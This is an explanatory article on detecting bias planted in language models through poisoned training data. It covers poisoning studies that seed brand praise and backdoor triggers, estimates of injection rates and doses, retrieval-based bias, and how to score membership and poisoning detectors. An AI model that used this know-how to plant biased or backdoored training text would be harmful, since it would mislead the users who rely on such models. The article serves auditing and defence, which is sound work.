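# Detecting bias from poisoned training data in language models

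## What it means for a model to absorb injected bias

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time, after training on a large collection of existing writing. Developers copy most of that writing from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. A company, government or hobbyist wanting to influence what chatbots say about a subject can therefore post text for that purpose where developers are likely to collect it. Detecting bias from poisoned training data means working out from the finished model whether someone did this and whether it worked.

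In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short question-and-answer texts that favour Citroen over its rival Renault and could appear as comments on a web page. In one, the question is which brand suits rural driving and rough roads, and the answer recommends Citroen for its stability and comfort. The researchers mixed 40 of the texts into the training data of small models and kept 20 for testing. They did the same for Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, and averaged the results. Immediately after training on the mixture, the models favoured the promoted names more than models of the same size trained without the texts.

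### How the praise gets into the model

Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, start out random. After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to slightly raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true or who paid for it. If "Citroen" follows "the better brand for rough roads is" often enough in the training text, its probability rises after those words, and usually after words with similar meaning too.

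A model's "preference" in this setting is a fact about probabilities. Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, each given the tokens before it, and the result is the probability of the whole answer. In practice researchers add logarithms, which avoids vanishingly small numbers:

log P(answer | question) = log p(token 1 | question) + log p(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

Graf and colleagues take a held-out answer that praises Citroen, swap the two brand names, and compare the log probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. A higher log probability for the pro-Citroen version counts as a preference for Citroen on that item. The model's score is the share of items that show this preference, and a model with no preference should score near 50%.

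Pre-training produces a model that continues text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers fine-tune it on a much smaller set of curated conversations, and often on human judgements of which of two answers is better. The base model is the model before a round of fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model is the result.

Training data can be poisoned at either stage, pre-training or fine-tuning. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) mixed 10 poisoned examples into 1,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, a realistic worry for anyone who downloads a dataset from a public repository. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can add documents to the pre-training data but has no control over later stages. They argue that this is the more practical way to poison a commercial model, because developers often check their fine-tuning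 data by hand but cannot do that with trillions of tokens of web text.

Publishing a text is still a long way from getting it into a training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for web comments by simulating the injection on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Software that strips a page down to plain text kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of what remained got through the language and quality filters. Multiplied together, that gives about 0.13%. A Citroen enthusiast who wants 250 pages in the final corpus would have to try roughly 190,000. A script can manage that, but an auditor who finds a forum full of suspicious Citroen praise has so far learned something about the forum and nothing about any model. (The estimate also rests on one openly published filtering pipeline. Other developers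 filter differently.)

### Poisoning, and the bias it leaves

Data poisoning is placing chosen text in a model's training data to change the model's behaviour. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes it similarly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as an adversary controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), a software-security checklist, names biases among the results, along with security holes.

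Absorbed bias is a measurable preference or claim that the model expresses because of injected training text, not because of anything in the prompt. It is a property of the model, whereas poisoning is an act that can fail to produce it. The person who wrote the text may not have been thinking of language models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied news that the Chinese state scripts or curates for human readers and that ends up in training data. They describe the mechanism as similar to poisoning but not dependent on intent. Intent hardly matters to an auditor, since no measurement on the model will reveal it.

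Much of the research on poisoning concerns a different danger, the backdoor. The attacker ties the unwanted behaviour to a trigger, a string of characters, and the model behaves normally until that string appears. In one attack by Zhang and colleagues, the trigger made a chatbot produce gibberish. Without the trigger, the researchers could not distinguish the poisoned model's output from a clean model's on their measure of text quality. Their "belief manipulation" attack had no trigger and aimed to make the model favour one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson, for every user who asked.

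The Citroen texts work without a trigger, so an auditor can expose the preference by asking an ordinary question about cars. The question must, however, call for the type of writing that the bias affects. Sun and colleagues also used no trigger, but they trained their models to insert a chosen name or place in one type of writing, such as poems, while leaving other types almost unchanged. If someone had planted "Citroen" that way, a buyer's-guide question might not reveal the bias.

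### In the weights, or from a web search

Many chatbots now look things up before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, the usual design, software converts stored passages and the user's question into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt. Wu and Saxena (2025) showed in *Epistemic Bias Injection* that an attacker can bias answers without changing the model's weights, by planting passages that are factually correct but one-sided.

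Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had published a page on his own website ranking himself first among technology journalists at competitive hot-dog eating, based on a contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim. The OECD's incident monitor has a February 2026 entry on the case, *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*. A day is too short for new pre-training to be a plausible explanation, so the claim almost certainly came in through search. If Germain had taken the page down and nobody had repeated the claim, the effect should have disappeared too. By contrast, praise of Citroen that has shaped the weights stays there after every original page is gone.

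The same web page can influence a model both as training data and as a source it retrieves when answering. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, puts the state-media share of web data at up to 17.8% for Uyghur, and notes that models now retrieve from the open web as well as learning from it. An auditor testing for absorbed bias therefore has to switch retrieval off or use an interface without it. Developers also often put a system prompt, a hidden set of standing instructions, before the user's input. If it included an instruction to recommend Citroen, the result would look from outside exactly like a learned preference.

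### Three questions that are easy to run together

Suppose the auditor has an empty prompt, no web search, and a suspicion about Citroen. There are still three separate things to find out:

- **Membership:** did the training data contain this text?
- **Bias:** does the model hold the preference?
- **Cause:** did the text produce the preference?

A model can be trained on biased texts without ending up biased. In the largest models that Graf and colleagues trained, with 1.3 billion weights, the plainest version of the planted texts pushed the base model 18.2 points towards the promoted names. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, this bias was gone, and the model scored 0.3 points below a clean model trained in the same way without the injected text. A perfect membership test would correctly detect the Citroen texts in that chatbot's training data, but it would be wrong to conclude from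 this that the chatbot was biased.

A negative membership test can also be misleading. Some developers have another model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this on their planted material, roughly two-thirds of the belief claims survived the rewriting. The training data then no longer contains the original wording, so a test for that wording correctly comes back negative, even though the claim about Citroen is still in the data.

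In any field where people have brand loyalties, the most common mistake is probably to blame poisoned data for bias it did not cause. The clean models give a rough idea of how much bias a model can have without poisoning.

The smallest clean model preferred the names that the researchers had chosen to promote 55.3% of the time. The lowest dose of poison (0.001% of training tokens) raised that to 58.3%. Someone who saw only the poisoned model would measure a preference 8.3 percentage points above an even split and attribute all of it to the planted texts, when 5.3 of those points were there without them. The clean model's preference may come from ordinary text, for example if motoring journalists like Citroens. Developers also bias models themselves. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's acknowledgement that a change to its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic.

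So membership and bias can both be true while the text made no difference. The causal question is about a difference between two models:

effect of the text = score of the model trained with it − score of the same model trained without it

For the lightly poisoned model above, the difference is 58.3 − 55.3, or 3 points. Testing the poisoned model alone cannot give the second number, so a clean model is also needed.

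Nobody outside the developer can get a version of a commercial model trained on different data. Waight and colleagues would have liked to alter a large model's training data and measure what changed, but the training details are secret and training many models from scratch costs too much. Instead, they took Llama 2 13b, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pre-training separately on three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news matched for topic and date, and a random sample of Chinese web text containing neither.

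All three made the model more favourable to the Chinese government than the base model was, and the scripted news had the strongest effect. If the researchers had compared the results only with the base model, they would have credited state scripts with an effect that Chinese text in general partly produces. The matched news lets them separate the two. The experiment shows that such text can shift a small open model, but it doesn't establish that it shifted ChatGPT. To argue that it did, they rely on several kinds of evidence that point the same way, and they concede that "No single piece of evidence is decisive on its own". Outside auditors usually seem to be in the same position.

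The effects of poison added during fine-tuning are easier to identify, because the base model often still exists and anyone can test it. Sun and colleagues checked their models before fine-tuning and found no mentions of the planted names on unrelated tasks, so they could attribute the later leaks to the poison. This comparison works well for a strange marker that a model would rarely produce by chance. A mild preference for one car maker is harder to attribute to poison, since fine-tuning on clean data could also shift it by a few points.

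### What a detector examines, and what it needs to see

Detectors differ in what they classify. Some classify a single text, such as the comment about rough roads, as a member (in the training data) or a non-member. Others classify a whole dataset or source, such as all 40 Citroen texts, a newspaper's archive, or a benchmark. A third kind classifies a model as biased or not.

Percentages that measure different things can't be compared, even within one study. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training corpus to state-coordinated media, which describes the dataset. They also found that commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive state-media phrases from their first ten words, which describes how often the models reproduced specific text. On the paper's companion site, they report that human annotators found the Chinese-language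 answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons, and only this figure describes how a model answers.

Access limits which of these tests an auditor can run. With black-box access, the auditor sees only outputs, and can ask about cars a few hundred times and count the recommendations. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, which the name-swap comparison requires. White-box access adds the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes a text). NIST defines these categories slightly differently, by how much an attacker knows. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, and its grey-box category covers everything between full and minimal knowledge. The difference matters in practice because an auditor with a downloaded model often has all of the weights and none of the training data.

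| Family of detector | Unit | Question it addresses | Access it usually needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference: inferring from a model's behaviour whether a given text is a member | Text | Membership | Grey-box; black-box if the model recites the text |
| Contamination detection: testing whether a source was in the training data | Dataset | Membership | Mostly grey-box |
| Probe: a small classifier trained on the model's activations | Model, or a single answer | Bias | White-box |
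| Search of the model's answers | Model | Bias | Black-box |
| Training with and without the text | Pair of models | Cause | Control of the training run |

A detector's score, such as its AUC (how reliably it ranks positive cases above negative ones), applies to only one row of this table. A membership test that almost perfectly separates the Citroen comments a chatbot was trained on from those it wasn't may be a very poor predictor of whether the chatbot will recommend a Citroen.

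## How a detector is scored by AUC and by precision at fixed recall

Most detectors give each case a score rather than a yes or no, and the auditor has to choose how high the score must be to count as a finding. Suppose an auditor runs a membership test on ten forum comments about Citroen. The test scores each comment between 0 and 1, with higher scores for comments that look more like training data. The developer later reveals that four of the ten were members of the training data. The scores in this table are fictional. For each row, the last three columns show the result of flagging that comment and every comment above it.

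| Score | In the training data? | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.80 | No | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.60 | No | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.50 | No | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 | Yes | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.30 | No | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.20 | No | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| 0.10 | No | 100% | 100% | 40% |

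With the threshold at 0.70, the ten comments fall into four groups. Statisticians call the layout a confusion table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Member | 3 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) |
| Non-member | 1 (false positive) | 5 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of members that the auditor flags, 3 of 4. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the auditor flags, 1 of 6. Each of these uses a single row. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are members, also 3 of 4, and it uses the "flagged" column, which combines the two rows. So of the three, only precision depends on how many members and non-members the auditor started with.

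The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the auditor lowers the threshold one comment at a time. It starts at the bottom left, where the auditor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the auditor flags everything. Each flagged member moves the curve up a step, and each flagged non-member moves it right. Random scores would follow the diagonal on average. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Here precision starts at 100% and ends at 40%, the share of members among the ten comments, because the auditor has by then flagged them all.

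AUC is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the fraction of member/non-member pairs in which the member has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Four members and six non-members make 24 pairs. The top two members each outscore all six non-members, the third outscores five, and the last outscores three, so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83.

Unlike AUC, precision at fixed recall requires a threshold. The auditor decides to find, say, 75% of the members, lowers the threshold until the detector finds that many, and calculates the precision, which here is also 75%.

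### Why prevalence changes one score and not the other

Now suppose the forum had sixty non-members, ten with each of the six non-member scores above. The member has the higher score in 200 of 240 pairs, so the AUC is still 0.83. Recall and the false positive rate at the 0.70 threshold are also unchanged. But the auditor flags three members and ten non-members, so precision drops from 75% to 23%.

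The general formula is:

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the prevalence, r the recall, and f the false positive rate at the threshold that reaches r. As shares of all the cases examined, p·r is the positives that the detector flags and (1 − p)·f is the negatives that it flags by mistake. For the original ten comments, that is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 against 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1, and 0.3/0.4 gives the 75% again. The same formula in terms of odds is easier to do in one's head:

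odds that a flagged case is positive = p/(1 − p) × r/f

The detector determines the ratio r/f, and p/(1 − p) is the auditor's odds before the test. When r/f is 4.5, the test raises the odds for the ten comments from 4:6 to 3:1.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example of the same effect. Their classifier has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% on two sets of 20 cases each. Its precision is 60% on the set where half the cases are positive and 33% on the set where a quarter are. They argue that ROC plots are misleading when negatives heavily outnumber positives. The ROC curve is still accurate, and for a known prevalence, each point on it corresponds to exactly one point on the precision-recall curve.

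McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally better than AUC for comparing models when positives are rare, although the claim that it is better is common in machine learning. They also show that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. Their argument is about choosing between models by a single summary area. An auditor who wants to know what share of accusations will be correct needs the precision at one particular threshold, which neither area provides.

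The filtering rates that Graf and colleagues measured for planted web comments give a rough estimate of the prevalence an auditor should expect. Only about 4% of comments planted on pages that a crawler had already copied would reach the training data, so an auditor who tests every suspicious comment on those pages should expect most of them not to be in the training data. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for the share of downloadable chatbots that someone has poisoned.

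### Two detectors at the same recall

The calculation below uses two idealised detectors, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.98, to show how high an AUC needs to be. The lower value is close to the 0.683 that Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured for single texts in a small model in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The higher value is close to the 0.982 that Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) report in *Localize-and-Detect* for a detector that looks for planted content in a fine-tuned model's answers. Each case in that test was one model on one task, and the researchers specified which task the detector should examine.

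Assume that negatives have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that positives have the same spread around a higher mean, d. The difference between a random positive and a random negative is then also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.68 gives d = 0.66, and 0.98 gives d = 2.90. To catch 80% of positives, the threshold must sit 0.84 standard deviations below their mean. The false positive rate is the share of negatives above that point, 1 − Φ(d − 0.84).

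| | AUC 0.68 | AUC 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate at recall 0.8 | 57% | 2% |
| Precision at recall 0.8, prevalence 50% | 58% | 98% |
| Precision at recall 0.8, prevalence 10% | 13% | 82% |
| Precision at recall 0.8, prevalence 1% | 1.4% | 29% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 4.8% | 72% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.8% | 43% |

In a set of 10,000 comments with 100 members, both detectors find 80 of the members. The weaker one also flags about 5,660 comments that the model was not trained on, so a person checking the flagged comments would go through about 72 for every real member. The stronger one flags about 194 non-members, which is tolerable for a first screening but would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, because seven out of ten flags would be wrong. For 90% precision at this recall and prevalence, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.09%,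 about one non-member in 1,100.

Real scores rarely follow two normal curves, so a precision calculated this way from a published AUC should not be treated as a measurement. In *Localize-and-Detect*, 77 of the 108 poisoned models scored above all 430 evaluations on clean models. If the scores had followed two normal curves with the same AUC, a threshold that caught 77 poisoned models would also have flagged three or four clean evaluations. Another detector could have an AUC of 0.98 and do worse than the table suggests.

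### Why membership studies fix the false positive rate instead

Studies of membership inference usually report recall at a very low fixed false positive rate, often 1% or 0.1%, rather than precision at a fixed recall. The practice comes from privacy research, where an attacker wants to show that a particular person's record was in a training set, such as a hospital's.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for reporting recall at a low false positive rate, using the example of an image classifier trained on half of a set of 50,000 pictures. The paper tests a simple detector that treats a low loss (a small prediction error) as a sign of membership. The detector was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right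 only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it rated least likely to be members, it was always right. The detector was therefore good at recognising non-members but useless for identifying members, and its recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% was zero.

An attack that identifies 0.1% of the training set's members with certainty and guesses about everybody else has an AUC barely above 0.5, yet it completely breaches the privacy of those few people. Carlini and colleagues object to AUC because it averages over all false positive rates, including those above 50%, which are too high for a practical attack. They prefer recall at a fixed false positive rate to precision because the proportion of members is often unknown.

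Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, had started from the same problem and drawn a different conclusion. Earlier studies tested their attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. Jayaraman and colleagues thought this unrealistic and proposed reporting precision for a stated ratio of non-members to members, which they write as γ:

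precision = r / (r + γ·f), with γ = (1 − p)/p

This is the earlier formula with numerator and denominator divided by p. On a model trained on shoppers' purchase records, the best precision of a loss-based attack fell from 73.0% at γ = 1 to 21.2% at γ = 10. Another attack, which combined the loss with a second signal, fell only from 98.0% to 97.5%, because it flagged so few non-members that having ten times as many made little difference. However, it found only about one member in a thousand in the balanced test.

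Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, complained that studies reported accuracy, precision and recall only for members, which left out high false positive rates. This omission matters most in practice, where non-members are the majority.

Current work on language models mostly reports both AUC and a score at a fixed operating point. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports AUC for overall discrimination, recall at a 1% false positive rate for practical audits, and recall at 0.1% for cases where false positives are especially harmful. These figures can differ greatly for the same detector. The method in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) has an average AUC of 0.826 over six datasets, but its recall is 19.8% at a 1% false positive rate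 on one dataset and 2.6% at 0.1% on another.

A detector with a higher AUC than another can still find fewer positives at a low false positive rate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain threshold on the model's output with a more elaborate attack on the same image classifiers. The plain threshold had the higher AUC, 60.0% against 55.6%. But at a 0.1% false positive rate, it found 0.1% of training-set members, no better than chance, while the elaborate attack found 3.3%.

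Whether a detector achieves a fixed false positive rate also depends on how its threshold was set. An outside auditor can't set the threshold on the target model, since that would require knowing which texts are members. Auditors usually set it on shadow models instead, which they train on similar data and whose members they therefore know. Using shadow models, Jebreel and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. On classifiers with good protection against overfitting, they got 0.033% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points between target models. Precision was 91% at 10% prevalence and 67% at 1% prevalence, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for the second figure. When they set the threshold on the target model's own data, precision was 100% at any prevalence, so it is worth checking how a study set its threshold.

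### Converting between the two, and choosing one

Recall at a stated false positive rate is one point on the ROC curve, and combining it with the prevalence of positives gives the precision. The window-based method has a recall of 19.8% at a 1% false positive rate, so its precision is 95% on a balanced test set and 17% when only 1% of examples are positive.

Going the other way, if a study reports precision q at recall r on a test set with prevalence p, then:

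f = r · p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)·q)

Suppose a study reports 90% precision at 50% recall, using equal numbers of members and non-members. The false positive rate f is then 5.6%. If only 1% of the examples were members, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 8%. Carlini and colleagues reviewed papers that consistently reported precision and recall, and found equivalent false positive rates between 3% and 40%, which they considered too high to be useful.

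Each of these conversions applies at a single threshold. Recall at a 1% false positive rate can't be converted into precision at 80% recall, because the two usually lie at different points on the ROC curve. If a study publishes the whole curve, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, readers can find whichever point they need.

An auditor's choice depends mostly on which mistake is worse. Someone who intends to say publicly that a company trained on a particular text, or that a named model is poisoned, should fix a very low false positive rate and accept that the test will miss most cases. Someone who has to clean a dataset should fix the recall. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, point out that if a detector misses some of the test questions that leaked into a model's training data, the remaining ones can keep inflating the model's score. An auditor filtering such questions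 should decide how much leakage is tolerable, set the recall accordingly, and then check precision to see how many good questions the filter would throw away. Recall should also be fixed in a first screening of many models, when a person will check every flag.

AUC is best for choosing between detectors before setting a threshold, and for comparing results from test sets with different proportions of positives. It's a poor guide to whether any single finding is correct. Anyone reporting precision should also state the prevalence or, if it's unknown, as it usually is, give the precision at several plausible prevalences.

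### Scores below 0.5, recalls out of reach, and small samples

An AUC below 0.5 means that negatives outscore positives more often than not. An AUC of 0.2 on hundreds of cases probably means that the score contains real information but has the wrong sign, and reversing it would give 0.8. The precision-recall curve also rises where it would normally fall. *Predicting and Validating Protein Interactions Using Network Structure*, a biology paper, calls this "perverse retrieval". The auditor must then confirm the reversed detector on fresh cases, because anyone who picks the direction after seeing the result can get at least 0.5 from pure noise.

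When an AUC is just below 0.5, the overall ranking usually differs from chance only by noise. One variant of the attack that Jebreel and colleagues tested had an average AUC of 49.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Reversing its scores would have been a mistake, because at a 0.1% false positive rate it found 1.5% of members, about fifteen times as many as guessing would.

Sometimes no threshold gives the recall an auditor wants. Among the ten Citroen comments, recall jumps from 75% to 100%, so "precision at 80% recall" can only mean the precision at 100%, which is 57%. Tied scores cause bigger gaps. In the purchase-record experiment by Jayaraman and colleagues, about 960 of 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero. Any threshold that flagged one of them flagged them all, so the loss-based attack couldn't get below a false positive rate of about 10%, and there is no recall to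 report at a 1% false positive rate. On a dataset of news articles, the lowest false positive rate it could reach was about 33%.

Filtering can also limit recall. The complete *Localize-and-Detect* audit first picks the three tasks, out of 141, on which fine-tuning seems to have changed the model most, and searches for planted content only in those. If the poisoned task isn't among the three, the second step can't detect it at any threshold. Sun and colleagues count an audit as correct only if it names the right task, so the method can catch at most 72 of 108 poisoned models, or 67%. The correct entry for precision at 80% recall is therefore "not reached", even though the second step alone has an AUC of 0.982. Some software hides this limit by giving all unscored cases the same default score. The ROC curve then runs in a straight line to the top right corner, as Saito and Rehmsmeier show,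 but past the start of that line the only available threshold is the one that flags every case.

All of these numbers are unreliable when the sample is small. The ten comments gave an AUC of 0.83, but 12 of the 210 possible ways to arrange four members among ten ranks give an AUC at least that high, so random scores would do at least this well about 6% of the time. With 20 members and 20 non-members, a detector that scores at random still gets an AUC below 0.32 or above 0.68 about one time in twenty. A recall of 8 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%, while a recall of 80 out of 100 has one of 71% to 87%.

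The number of negatives matters even more for precision at low prevalence. The *Localize-and-Detect* audit flagged 1 of 30 clean models, a false positive rate of 3.3% with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 17%. At 1% prevalence, a detector with 80% recall and the same single false alarm in 30 could have a precision anywhere from 4% to 91%. Even the 430 clean evaluations without a false positive are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%, which would make about half of all flags wrong at the same recall and prevalence. That upper limit is optimistic, because the 430 evaluations came from only 30 models and are not independent.

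To show with the same confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs to test about 3,700 independent negatives without a false alarm. A test on texts therefore requires about 3,700 comments that the model can't have seen, and a test on models requires about 3,700 clean models.

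## What biased training data does to a model's answers

The size of a bias partly determines how easily an auditor can find it, and that size can change a lot between stages of a model's training. Graf and colleagues measured each of their models' preference for Citroen, Boeing and Pfizer after pre-training and again after fine-tuning on clean conversations. After pre-training, the preference in the largest model with the highest dose of planted text was 19.0 percentage points above a clean model's. After fine-tuning, the difference was only 2.6 points.

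### The swapped-name test

A model's score in this test is the share of held-out items with d above zero, where d is the log probability of the answer praising the promoted brand minus the log probability of the same answer with the brand names swapped. The two answers are otherwise identical, so the effects of length and style mostly cancel, but the effect of the names doesn't fully cancel. An answer praising Citroen usually mentions Citroen more often than Renault, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the word "Citroen" can score above 50% even if it doesn't favor Citroen's cars. Subtracting a clean model's score removes most of this effect.

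The score doesn't measure how strong a preference is. If the planted texts move d from −0.1 to 0.1, the item counts for the other brand, but moving d from 0.1 to 5 doesn't change the score. The test also makes the model choose between two answers the researchers wrote, while a real chatbot might say both brands are fine. A score of 71.5% therefore doesn't mean the model would recommend the promoted brand in 71.5% of conversations.

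Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on about 40 tokens per weight. They used a separate model for each brand pair and dose. The planted texts were written as conversations between a user and an assistant. The table shows the rise in preference, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three brand pairs.

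| Model size | Base, 0.001% of tokens | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

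These doses are shares of tokens, whereas the estimate that planted comments could reach a corpus through about 0.13% of web pages is a share of documents. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus they used. But a Wikipedia article is all Wikipedia, and a page with a planted comment is mostly somebody else's writing. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If a typical page has 1,000 tokens, comments on 0.13% of pages would make up about 0.0065% of the text, which falls between the two lower doses. Getting that far would mean planting a comment on every page that has a comment section. (The share in the finished corpus could be higher, since filters also throw away many pages without planted comments.)

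The test set has only 60 held-out items, 20 for each brand pair. A rise of 2.6 points amounts to one or two of the 60 answers changing, and 19.0 points to about eleven. A model that chose at random could easily score anywhere from 37% to 63%. Comparing two models on the same items is less noisy, because both will answer many of them the same way, but a 2.6-point rise in a single comparison is still weak evidence.

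The fine-tuned results are more convincing together, since all fifteen are above zero. But they aren't fifteen independent experiments, because the three doses at each size share a clean model and every row uses the same three brand pairs. A small bias probably survives fine-tuning in most of these models, though this test can't show whether the true figure at 1.3 billion weights is one point or six. The same authors also wrote both the held-out answers and the planted ones, and the two sets sound much alike, so the test can't show how far the preference extends to other requests, such as one for a family-car shortlist.

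### Why the bias fades in one study and persists in another

Among models trained with the highest dose of biased data, the smallest kept about 40% of its bias through fine-tuning and the largest about 14%. If larger models do lose more of their bias, that is reassuring about commercial chatbots, which are far larger than any of these. But a few points on 60 items are weak evidence for that trend.

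Some of the drop may come from a change in test format rather than from forgetting. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of the text it had been trained on, but the fine-tuned models in a chat format that the planted texts had not used. A preference can remain in the weights but show up less when the question is formatted differently. The format of the planted text seems to matter too. At 1.3 billion weights, texts marked "Q:" and "A:" left a rise of 2.2 points after fine-tuning, similar to the conversational texts, while unlabelled texts left none. An auditor who has the weights could put the same questions to a fine-tuned model in several formats.

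Zhang and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In their belief-manipulation experiment, they made 0.1% of pre-training tokens favour one side of each of 100 comparisons, 50 between products and 50 on factual matters, such as whether Texas is larger than California. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with example conversations and then with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The poisoned models still leaned consistently towards the promoted side.

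The word "persistent" makes the two findings seem to conflict more than they do. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, compared with a clean model, so a reliable rise of 2.6 points would qualify. They also used 1,000 held-out questions, enough to detect an effect that would be indistinguishable from noise with 60 questions.

The quantity of planted text is an unlikely explanation. Dividing 0.1% of 100 billion tokens evenly among 100 comparisons gives about a million tokens for each, while the largest Citroen model was trained on about 52 million tokens of praise for a single brand. The format is a more likely explanation, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as chats in the templates of five existing chatbots. None of these templates matched the one they later used for their own models, but the texts may still have resembled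 the final conversations more closely than forum comments do. The clean conversations used in post-training and the model sizes, which ran from 604 million to 7 billion weights, also differed. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

Whether a poisoned behaviour persists also depends on what the behaviour is. In the same study, an attack that made models produce gibberish after a trigger survived post-training even at 0.001% of tokens, while one meant to make them answer harmful requests didn't measurably survive at 0.1%. The researchers tested amounts below 0.1% only with the gibberish attack, so their 0.001% figure isn't evidence that so little text can create a lasting brand preference.

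### Whether a fixed number of texts is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern appeared with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, and in fine-tuning experiments with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

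These experiments tested backdoors rather than bias. A trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so clean data contains almost nothing to counteract what a model learns about it from the poisoned documents. Citroen and Renault do appear in ordinary text, and a larger corpus mentions them more often. A fixed number of poisoned texts might therefore be enough to implant a trigger but too few to create a brand preference. Souly and colleagues describe their backdoors as a "narrow subset" and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

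The Citroen experiment is a rough check on whether the idea carries over. Multiplying each model's training tokens by its dose gives the number of planted tokens it was trained on. The 65-million-weight model at 0.01% and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% were both trained on around 270,000, although the larger one was trained on eleven times as much clean text. Their preferences rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as many planted tokens, they rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The number of planted tokens therefore seems to predict the bias better than their share of the corpus does, at least for three brand pairs in small base models.

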